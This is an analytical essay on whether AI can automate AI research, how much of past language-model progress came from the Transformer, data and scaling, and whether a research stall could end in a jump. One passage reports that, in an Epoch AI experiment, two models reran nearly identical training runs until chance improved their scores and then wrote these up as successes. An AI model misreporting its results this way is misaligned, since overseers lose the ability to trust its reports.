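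OpenAI's November follow-up estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code used to run finished models.

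None of these tasks is the discovery of a new paradigm. In the September report, OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that very little of the agents' output is high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The work that agents can't do limits how much they can speed up discovery. Suppose they speed up 80% of the work behind a discovery tenfold and leave the other 20% unchanged. The whole process then runs 3.6 times faster, and it could never run more than five times faster, however fast the agents became. If they can't do half of the work, the limit is a factor of two. For a new paradigm, much of the difficulty may be in choosing what to try, which OpenAI's researchers have kept for themselves.

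Epoch AI tested that part more directly in an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models had to invent a method for improving an LLM after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their methods with a technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to do everything from proposing ideas to analyzing the results.

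Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for speed. That gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then presented the results as successes in their write-ups.

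Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. The test covers a single invention that is fairly modest compared with the Transformer, so the failure is more informative than a success would have been. But Owen and Bye also describe progress as exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models would have a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that tests AI models, report the same trend in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

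Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Lindy's formula gives a discovery as large as the Transformer only about a 10% chance of arriving within a year, so he must either expect the rate to rise steeply or have smaller breakthroughs in mind. He can see unreleased models, but his employer benefits when people believe in rapid progress. Still, he isn't simply advertising, since he also wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

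### From checkable problems to new learning methods

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, to answer people who doubted that a much better AI paradigm could exist without someone having found it. A proof would have earned a million dollars and lasting fame, but nobody had found one. Byrnes imagined the reply that billions of dollars of investment would surely have produced a proof, and answered that this was possible but not certain.

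An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026. This weakens the suggestion that money might not buy such a discovery, although most of the money went into building general AI systems rather than into the hypothesis. It also counts against Byrnes's expectation that LLMs will help find the next paradigm only as much as earlier research tools like search engines and programming libraries did. But the proof supports his original point. It could have been found at any time since 1859, yet the world's best mathematicians missed it for 167 years, and a better learning method could also be findable now without anyone having noticed it.

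This success is evidence about AI research only to the extent that searching for a proof resembles searching for a new learning method. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, and a computer can check a fully formal proof of it line by line. An AI system can therefore try a huge number of approaches and easily discard the failures. But nobody can state exactly what a new learning method must do to lead to AGI, and a promising result in a small model may not hold in a large one.

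Suppose one candidate method in 10,000 is a real discovery. Finding it with a perfect test that costs $1,000 per candidate would cost about $10 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. But if the test also passes 1% of the useless candidates, it produces about 100 false leads for every real discovery, and each needs a larger and more expensive test. A proof checker produces almost no false leads. Epoch AI's experiment shows how serious a problem false leads could be in AI research, because the models were able to present random variation as progress.

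*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same distinction. It argues that agents now do well on research tasks whose results are easy to verify, but that much of AI research is not like that. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A case that attracted attention in July 2026 fits this pattern. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol chose the settings and chips for training another model and ran the training script after only a brief prompt. Sol's execution was impressive, but it was following a known procedure rather than inventing a new one.

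AI research is probably more like mathematics than it seems. Many AI methods have measurable aims, such as reaching the same accuracy with less compute, and the experiments that showed the Transformer's value now cost very little. An AI system that could propose ideas of that quality could recognize some of them without a perfect test. Mathematics also required more than checking. Blind search through possible proofs would never have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the AI systems had to find good ideas, and at least some of that ability may carry over to AI research.

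AI will most likely speed up refinements before discoveries, because refinements are easier to measure. In the earlier formula, *g* would rise before *λ*. Faster refinement would keep the current paradigm improving for longer, giving researchers and their AI systems more time to find its successor before progress stalls.

### Whether faster research speeds itself up

The most dramatic forecasts assume a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that increases in AI's output bring sharply diminishing returns, and that maintaining the current pace already takes exponentially more resources. On his account, better AI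 may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

In a simple model of the loop, each unit of progress leads to *r* further units by improving the research that follows. The total effect of one unit is then 1 + *r* + *r*^2 + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. The loop sustains itself only when *r* reaches 1. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, as he estimates, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only about 11% to 25% to the original gain.

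Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that a breakthrough could change his conclusion. His estimate describes the loop under current methods, so a new paradigm could have a different *r*. Even a loop far too weak to run away could shorten the wait for that paradigm. If AI doubled the rate of discovery once and then had no further effect, the median wait would fall from nine years to four and a half.

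## How much of past AI progress came from a few large discoveries

A long wait for a discovery matters more if the discovery is large. The size of a discovery is easier to measure than how often discoveries arrive, because researchers can rebuild an old method, train it alongside the new one and compare the results. In such experiments on language models, most of the measured gain in training efficiency comes from one discovery, the Transformer. But much of that gain appeared gradually, as developers added compute, and the experiments mostly leave out better training data, which may have mattered a great deal.

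### Measuring a discovery in compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the function *f*(*C*) such that the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) does as well as the old one with compute *C*. For a scale-dependent improvement, *f* grows with *C*, so a test on small models understates the gain in large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that does little for small models but a lot for large ones.

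Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from better methods using the scores of 231 models on standard text-prediction tests, each model's size, and the amount of text it learned from. They fitted a formula that assumes better methods make compute more effective at a steady rate. On this fit, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023.

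Ho and colleagues were wary of that total because their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. Their preferred formula also assumes no change in how steeply performance improves with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a similar assumption in its main estimate because there was too little data to test the alternative.

### Taking a small Transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues used experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score.

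Most components gave small gains. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range gave a 1.87-fold gain, but simplifying that step gave only 1.09-fold. A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67-fold. A better way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold, and a new activation function gave 1.17-fold. Different schedules for the size of the training steps gave less than 1.05-fold.

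The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the earlier standard) to Transformers, predicts a total gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. For the changes made after 2017 alone, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a modern engine by replacing it with a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers probably exaggerates progress in the same way.

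They then added published estimates for changes they couldn't test well: twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, about threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. That brought the total to about 76-fold, still smaller than 22,000-fold by a factor of 290.

### LSTMs against Transformers

Transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows, an effect that the experiments on small models did not capture. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. They subtracted the part of the prediction error that no model could remove, since text is partly unpredictable. The remaining error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

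Ten times more compute cuts the remaining error by 19% in a Transformer but only 14% in an LSTM. To keep up with a Transformer that gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times more, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Replacing the Transformer's newer components with older versions hardly changed how fast its error fell as compute grew, which suggests that those refinements give about the same advantage at any scale.

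The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more text. Under a 2020 rule named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, developers put most of any increase in compute into larger models. The 2022 study that introduced the Chinchilla model found that model size and text should grow together. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction gives a gain of only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023.

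Extending the curves to that level gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, and everything else for about 2.6-fold. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of the gain, and the Transformer alone for 72%. The Transformer is the only large discovery among these changes, since the Chinchilla correction fixed a mistaken rule rather than introducing a new method.

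The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small unmeasured improvements or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

### How one discovery produces a smooth trend

Suppose everyone switches from LSTMs to the Transformer in 2017 and nobody improves an algorithm again. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at 2017 levels of compute, an LSTM would need about 77 times as much compute to match a Transformer. The next year, developers use about four times more compute. Transformers benefit more from the increase than LSTMs would, so an LSTM would need more than 77 times as much compute to match the new models, and the gap widens again the year after.

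Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency, measured against LSTMs, grows about 63% a year as spending on compute rises. At that rate, a 77-fold gain in 2017 would become about 1,400-fold by 2023. This growth comes from one discovery and six years of spending on compute, but on a logarithmic chart it is a straight line, just as it would be if it came from a steady stream of inventions.

The trend disappears when the same models are compared with a different baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, and the models' gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so the growth rate is zero. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with recent Transformers shows whether algorithms are still improving. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much more compute the old method would need. A forecaster who extends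 the 63% trend can therefore keep measuring progress over LSTMs even if nobody finds a better algorithm.

In the formula *g* + *λ* × *s*, a discovery's immediate gain counts toward *s*, but its gradual gains count toward *g*, the steady improvement between discoveries. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that large discoveries don't matter. Because the gradual gains depend on growing compute, those from the last discovery would stop if compute growth stalled. A scale-dependent discovery could also bring a larger immediate gain if it came later, when developers had more compute.

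Added compute seems to account for most of the visible progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines the 54-percentage-point gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from Meta's LLaMA-2-70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In its statistical breakdown, scaling alone contributes more than 54 points, and effects specific to the two models partly offset that contribution.

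### How reliable the extrapolation is

The 3,360-fold figure is based on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 assumes the curves continue unchanged over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating."

Small errors in the exponents change the total a lot over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an earlier total of 6,930-fold from the same research. The part that doesn't depend on scale is about 2.6-fold in both versions, or roughly 9% a year, so the revision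 came almost entirely from the extrapolated part.

The LSTMs may also have been a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately used the kind that was available before the Transformer, and they found little published guidance on training larger ones. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modernized LSTM, in 672 training runs with models of up to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM predicted text better at every level of compute tested, so the poor scaling seems specific to the older LSTM design. This suggests that better LSTMs might eventually have provided part of the Transformer's gain. It doesn't show that the field could have done without the Transformer, because the designers of xLSTM could draw on years of work on Transformers.

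However, the experiments could understate the role of scale-dependent changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates that mixture-of-experts models give a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP or a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and that the gain grows with compute. Replacing the twofold estimate with sevenfold would raise the total to about 12,000-fold, with scale-dependent changes accounting for about 97% of it.

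Small tests can also miss a useful change. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes Canon layers, an addition to the Transformer that showed no clear benefit in a standard academic test on models with 1.3 billion parameters. With at least ten times as much training text from a better corpus, the layers improved the Transformer in every matched comparison. The researchers can't tell whether the quantity or the quality of the text made the difference.

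Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of training data, and they left out reinforcement learning, including the training behind reasoning models. Their results describe the efficiency of pretraining, which is only part of AI progress.

### Small improvements and better data

Steven Byrnes largely agrees that the Transformer was exceptional. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He puts the remaining improvements into four other groups:

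- Methods for handling long texts were probably very important, but he doesn't know how to measure their effect.
- Optimizations for particular chips and training setups require constant work but have a ceiling, since no chip can run above 100% of its capacity.
- Better data includes text written by experts and text generated by stronger models.
- Human feedback, reasoning training and tools have given models new abilities, which a measure of efficiency doesn't capture well.

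Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that the reduction could come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), learning algorithms (5-fold), optimizations (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

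Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much higher estimate in 2025, guessing that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of compute by about four each year. In the passage, which Byrnes quotes, Amodei described frequent gains of about 1.2-fold, occasional ones of about twofold, and rare ones of about tenfold. Byrnes suspects some double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilization might fall from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone might count that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the engineers only restored the earlier efficiency. However, Amodei has seen methods that his company keeps secret, and Byrnes acknowledges that he himself has never trained an LLM.

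In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the role of data directly. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the different combinations. With 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain on a set of fairly easy benchmarks, while six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a 15-fold gain, or about 1.57-fold a year. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which would have been 44-fold.

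The comparison begins after the Transformer arrived, so the result does not show that data mattered more than the Transformer. Patel and Han also think newer model designs were mainly valuable for keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that would not appear in small runs. Careful data selection may help less at larger scale, since a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can't keep improving that archive forever.

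According to Epoch AI, the best argument for the importance of data comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often artificial text aimed at the tasks they want models to do, and they spend billions of dollars on it. The Chinese model Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but is much more capable. Training a model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so this kind of gain reduces the compute needed for existing abilities more readily than it advances the frontier.

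Epoch AI concludes that data and scale-dependent discoveries both mattered, but that neither fully explains the measured rates. It notes that capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent discoveries do. Both seem to me to have mattered in pretraining too, with data supplying much of the steady gain after 2019 and the Transformer making it possible to use far more data and compute.

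### Whether invention is a discrete search

People debating AGI online often disagree about whether a series of small changes could ever lead to a new paradigm. One side argues that invention is a discrete search. Nobody invented the airplane by gradually modifying carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. Evolution can reach new designs in small steps because the animals in between also survive, but the designs between an old technology and a new one may not work at all. On this view, AGI will probably come from a line of research that is now out of favor, and improving LLMs will not lead to it.

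The other side replies that many independent sources of small improvements are enough for steady progress, even without a continuous path between designs. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations, each of which made training about 14% faster on average. Even the Transformer combined several ideas, and its central one, attention, had improved machine translation three years earlier.

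These arguments are partly about different things. A design can change abruptly while performance changes smoothly, for example if the new design starts out only slightly better than the old one. The Transformer was very different from earlier language networks, yet the best text-prediction scores did not obviously jump when it arrived. The examples of airplanes and bombs therefore support the claim that AGI may need a new design, but they don't show how large the first gain from it would be. The training contest shows how much refinement can achieve on a fixed task, but not that refinement could supply an ability that the basic design lacks.

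### The step sizes that fit the evidence

The table converts compute-equivalent gains into years of earlier progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that compute requirements halve every eight months, which is 1.5 doublings of efficiency a year. They also cite an estimate that the compute used in training doubled about every six months, which adds about two doublings a year. The table therefore uses 1.5 doublings a year for algorithmic progress alone and 3.5 for overall progress.

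| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Worth in algorithmic progress | Worth in overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better representation of word order | 1.44-fold | 4 months | 2 months |
| Chinchilla correction, at 2023 compute | 3.7-fold | 1.3 years | 6 months |
| Transformer, estimate by Ho and colleagues | 7.2-fold | 1.9 years | 10 months |
| Transformer, extrapolated to 2017 compute | 77-fold | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |
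| Transformer, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 352-fold | 5.6 years | 2.4 years |

The two estimates for the Transformer's arrival differ by a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues give a range of 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold, and their method attributes some of the later gains to the general trend. They also cite a direct comparison on translation where a Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a network from 2014. The true gain could be anywhere from several-fold to several dozenfold, or somewhat higher. The largest discovery in recent language modeling was therefore worth roughly six months to two years of overall progress when it arrived. Early reasoning models, with an estimated gain of about tenfold, fall within the same range.

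Steps of this size matter, but they are much smaller than a sudden leap to superintelligence would require. A discovery worth twenty years of overall progress at these rates would need a gain of about 10^21, or about 10^12 if compute growth were the only source of progress. No discovery in the record of language models has produced a gain close to either figure.

The record is short, however, and covers changes within deep learning, not its arrival. A compute-equivalent gain also has no finite value if the old method could never match the new one with any amount of compute. Byrnes expects a future paradigm of that sort, which would learn without large collections of human text. He reads the small gains since the Transformer as weak evidence that researchers quickly reach the limits of a given approach, and so that such a paradigm could mature quickly. That argument is about progress after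 a discovery. The measured gains in language models don't directly support the expectation that the discovery itself will be enormous, but they can't rule it out.

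## What builds up during a stall and how it could produce a jump

The Transformer was worth roughly six months to two years of overall progress when it arrived, and its advantage grew as developers added compute. A field that found such a method late could immediately apply it to all the compute it had built up in the meantime, so the jump could be large even if the discovery were ordinary. Its size would depend on whether chips, money and skill accumulate while progress is slow, and on how long researchers can overlook a method that becomes more valuable every year.

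### Why a late arrival might be abrupt

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented the stall-then-jump argument at a philosophy conference in Munich in 2010. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010) summarizes the common forecast they were responding to. In that forecast, computers with more processing power than a human brain would become cheap within several decades, and programmers would write human-level software within two decades after that, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060.

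They doubted that software would follow hardware so quickly. In his summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg notes that hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and computer science had 20 times as many people, without an equally radical improvement in AI. They attributed this to a serial bottleneck, in which some experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten years. If so, AI progress should be slow, intermittent and perhaps unpredictable.

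Hardware keeps improving while the software is missing. If the software is easy, the first human-level AI will need nearly the largest computer its developers can afford, leaving little capacity for more copies, and any intelligence explosion will at first go only as fast as hardware improves. If the software is hard, computers will be powerful enough years before anyone knows how to write it, and the finished program could immediately run in many copies, or faster, or at a larger size. If hardware doubles every two years, a twenty-year wait leaves room for about a thousand copies, and a forty-year wait for about a million. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently that human-level AI will arrive both late and gradually.

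This assumes that the spare hardware would exist whether or not AI was improving, which was natural to assume in 2010, when the whole computer industry benefited from Moore's law. The assumption is weaker now that companies build their largest data centers specifically for AI. The claim that an early arrival would be gradual is also less plausible now. Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so even without a stall, a company that had just trained a human-level AI would already have enough chips to run many copies.

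### One missing insight

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He describes the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort put into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, meaning the difficulty of improving it further. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary and discussion of the chapter, Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be very low if researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready. If recalcitrance falls to a tenth of its earlier level, the same effort brings improvement ten times as fast.

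Bostrom also names two reserves that a new system could draw on. One is content, because an AI that had just learned to read well could go through the whole internet and quickly learn a great deal. The other is hardware, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more.

In the reading group's discussion, one participant asked why these reserves would still be untouched. An AI that could read at high speed should have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and developers with a promising program that needed little hardware would already have bought more. The history of LLMs supports this objection, because they learned from much of the public internet while still far below human level, which used up part of the content reserve before any final insight could draw on it. Another participant replied that a less intelligent system might be unable to read at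 all, but admitted that the jump would then come from suddenly gaining that ability, which the reserve of text does not explain. The first participant also objected that a last insight of this kind seems rare on a large scale, and that one could tell the same story about any project.

An overhang makes a jump larger only to the extent that earlier systems could not use the same resources well. For example, LSTMs could use additional compute, but they gained less from it than Transformers did.

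### What accumulates, and what each input needs

Chips are the clearest example of an input that might accumulate. Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply that the compute developers can buy grows about 3.75-fold a year, with rising spending contributing a factor of 2.5 and better hardware a factor of 1.5. If a stall froze spending but hardware kept improving at the same rate, the same annual budget would buy about 58 times as much compute after ten years. At today's pace, that increase would take only three years. If spending instead fell by a third each year, developers would buy the same amount of new compute every year. Even the hardware improvement depends on somebody continuing to pay for new chip designs and factories.

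Money depends even more directly on progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which in turn produce better AI. A stall weakens this loop because the systems that would earn more revenue do not arrive. Revenue could still rise for some years as more people adopt existing systems, and those systems need chips to run. But investors who stop expecting better AI can put their money elsewhere, as they did in the AI winters, when funding for the field collapsed.

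After a discovery, funding can return faster than companies can build chip factories, so a stall that has shut down chip production would delay the jump. A sudden increase in funding also doesn't always speed up a technology. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply after the oil crisis of 1979. Several measures of progress in renewable energy show surprisingly little relationship to that funding, and some are almost straight lines.

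Other inputs last or build up under different conditions. Engineers need employers, and their experience with the old method may be only partly useful for the new one. Text, images and recordings accumulate through everyday life, but developers have to pay for material that experts write for training. Software tools cost little to preserve, though programmers will have tuned them for the old method.

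Part of the overhang exists even without a stall. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A company that found a much better method could move most of its experimental chips to a single project and almost immediately use up to ten times as much compute, equal to about 1.7 years of growth at present rates.

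Reasoning training may have benefited from reserves of this kind, even though it arrived while the industry was booming. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, described it as having an overhang of compute, data and possible efficiency improvements, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. His example of an obvious improvement, letting the model use tools while it reasons, still took OpenAI months.

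### If the Transformer had arrived in 2023

Suppose nobody had found the Transformer until 2023, rather than in 2017. The small-scale experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* give a rough idea of what would have happened. The compute used for notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year. Extrapolated to each year's compute, the experiments imply that a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows from about 77-fold in 2017 to about 1,400-fold in 2023. Multiplying the paper's separate estimates for 2023 gives about 1,700-fold for the same comparison.

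One measure of the field's progress is how much compute an LSTM would need to match the best model. If the compute available in 2017 is one unit, an LSTM would have needed 77 units to match the best Transformer of 2017 and nearly 7 million to match the best of 2023.

Suppose compute grows just as fast in the delayed history. By 2023 developers have 4,750 times as much compute as in 2017, but they can only use it on LSTMs, so the field stands at 4,750 units, a level it passed in 2019 on the actual path. Then someone invents the Transformer. If developers can use it at full scale immediately, the same compute counts for 1,400 times as much, and the field jumps to nearly 7 million units. This recovers almost four years of progress at once and puts the field back on the actual path.

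The delay would barely count as a stall on this measure. LSTMs would have kept improving about three-quarters as fast as the field actually did, because compute was still growing.

The jump from a new paradigm is larger the longer the paradigm takes to arrive. The Transformer's arrival in 2017 was equivalent to about 3 years of the progress LSTMs made from growth in compute. If it had arrived in 2023, it would have been equivalent to about 5 years, so each year of waiting would have added about a third of a year to the jump.

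The outcome is quite different if compute grows more slowly during the wait. The table assumes growth returns to 4.1-fold per year after the discovery.

| Yearly growth in compute, 2017–2023 | Compute in 2023 (2017 = 1) | Transformer's gain over the LSTM in 2023 | Years behind the actual path after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 4,750 | 1,400-fold | 0 |
| 2-fold | 64 | 325-fold | 3.0 |
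| 1.5-fold | 11 | 180-fold | 4.3 |
| None | 1 | 77-fold | 6.0 |

With 1.5-fold growth, which better hardware alone would provide, the discovery still causes a 180-fold jump, more than twice as large as in 2017. But the field remains more than four years behind. To catch up, developers would have to increase compute faster than they actually did, starting with about 400 times less of it.

The gains in the third column are extrapolations and could easily be wrong by a large factor. The last column is more reliable, because both histories use the same method after the discovery and the delayed field is behind only by the compute it didn't add. If compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale during the wait, the field ends up behind by half the length of the wait, whether the Transformer's advantage is a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold.

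The first row is also the least likely. Developers trained larger models mainly because Transformers used the compute so well. Companies with nothing better than LSTMs would have had less reason to spend, so something between the second and third rows seems more plausible. In that case, a six-year delay would have ended in a real jump, but the field would have permanently lost three or four years.

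### How growing compute can end the wait

The example also assumes that researchers could miss the Transformer for six years while its advantage grew from 77-fold to 1,400-fold. Forethought thinks such an oversight is unlikely to last, because the growth in compute that makes a scale-dependent method more valuable also makes it easier to notice. By 2026, it argues, a badly built Transformer might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, rather than 1,000, and researchers would need little skill or luck to notice.

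This limits how large an overhang can become. Suppose a new method has no advantage in training runs of 10^20 FLOP, but its advantage grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's did, giving a fivefold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 24-fold gain at 10^24. A researcher who tests it at 10^20 FLOP will probably drop it, but one who tests it at 10^22 would almost certainly notice the gain. If available compute grows fourfold a year, the field takes a little over three years to go from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and someone may well find the method before then.

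However, researchers can notice an idea's advantage only if they have tried it. Growing compute makes workable the ideas that people rejected after small tests, and it makes crude versions of a new design good enough to attract attention. It helps much less with ideas no one has had. The missing-insight argument is therefore strongest for discoveries unlike anything researchers are testing, and weakest for changes to the designs they already use.

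Some discoveries may have to wait for compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, which a shortage of power or capital could slow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better. In 2017, nobody could have benefited from a method that only begins to help at 10^26 FLOP, even if they understood it. Reasoning training may be a milder case, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward unless the model sometimes succeeds. Forethought reports suggestive evidence that the technique works poorly below a certain model size.

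If the next discovery requires a certain level of compute, the wait ends when compute reaches that level. Little compute is unused at that point, so there is little to produce a jump. If compute stops growing before then, the field stalls without the discovery, and unused compute doesn't build up.

A large reserve of one input can also be wasted if another is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues model this problem for the case where AI speeds up only some parts of AI research. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that use the same amount of compute. Reducing the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand cuts the total by only about half. They expect such one-sided improvements to cause temporary "growth spurts." The same arithmetic applies to a stall that leaves developers with a thousand times more chips but little new training data, unless the new method needs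 little data.

Techniques don't always become more useful with more compute. Forethought cites a study that found filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but eventually does harm as compute grows. A field that discovered filtering late would gain less from it, or nothing.

### A stall on purpose

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that could deliberately stall AI progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, and lower is better. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.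 In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), his example of a sufficient advance was a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called a week later for limits on how smart AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up.

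Such a limit would interrupt unusually fast progress. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If progress continued at that pace out of public view, a one-year cap would hold back as much improvement as seven years brought at the earlier rate. But the acceleration is recent, and the data come from one company. According to thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

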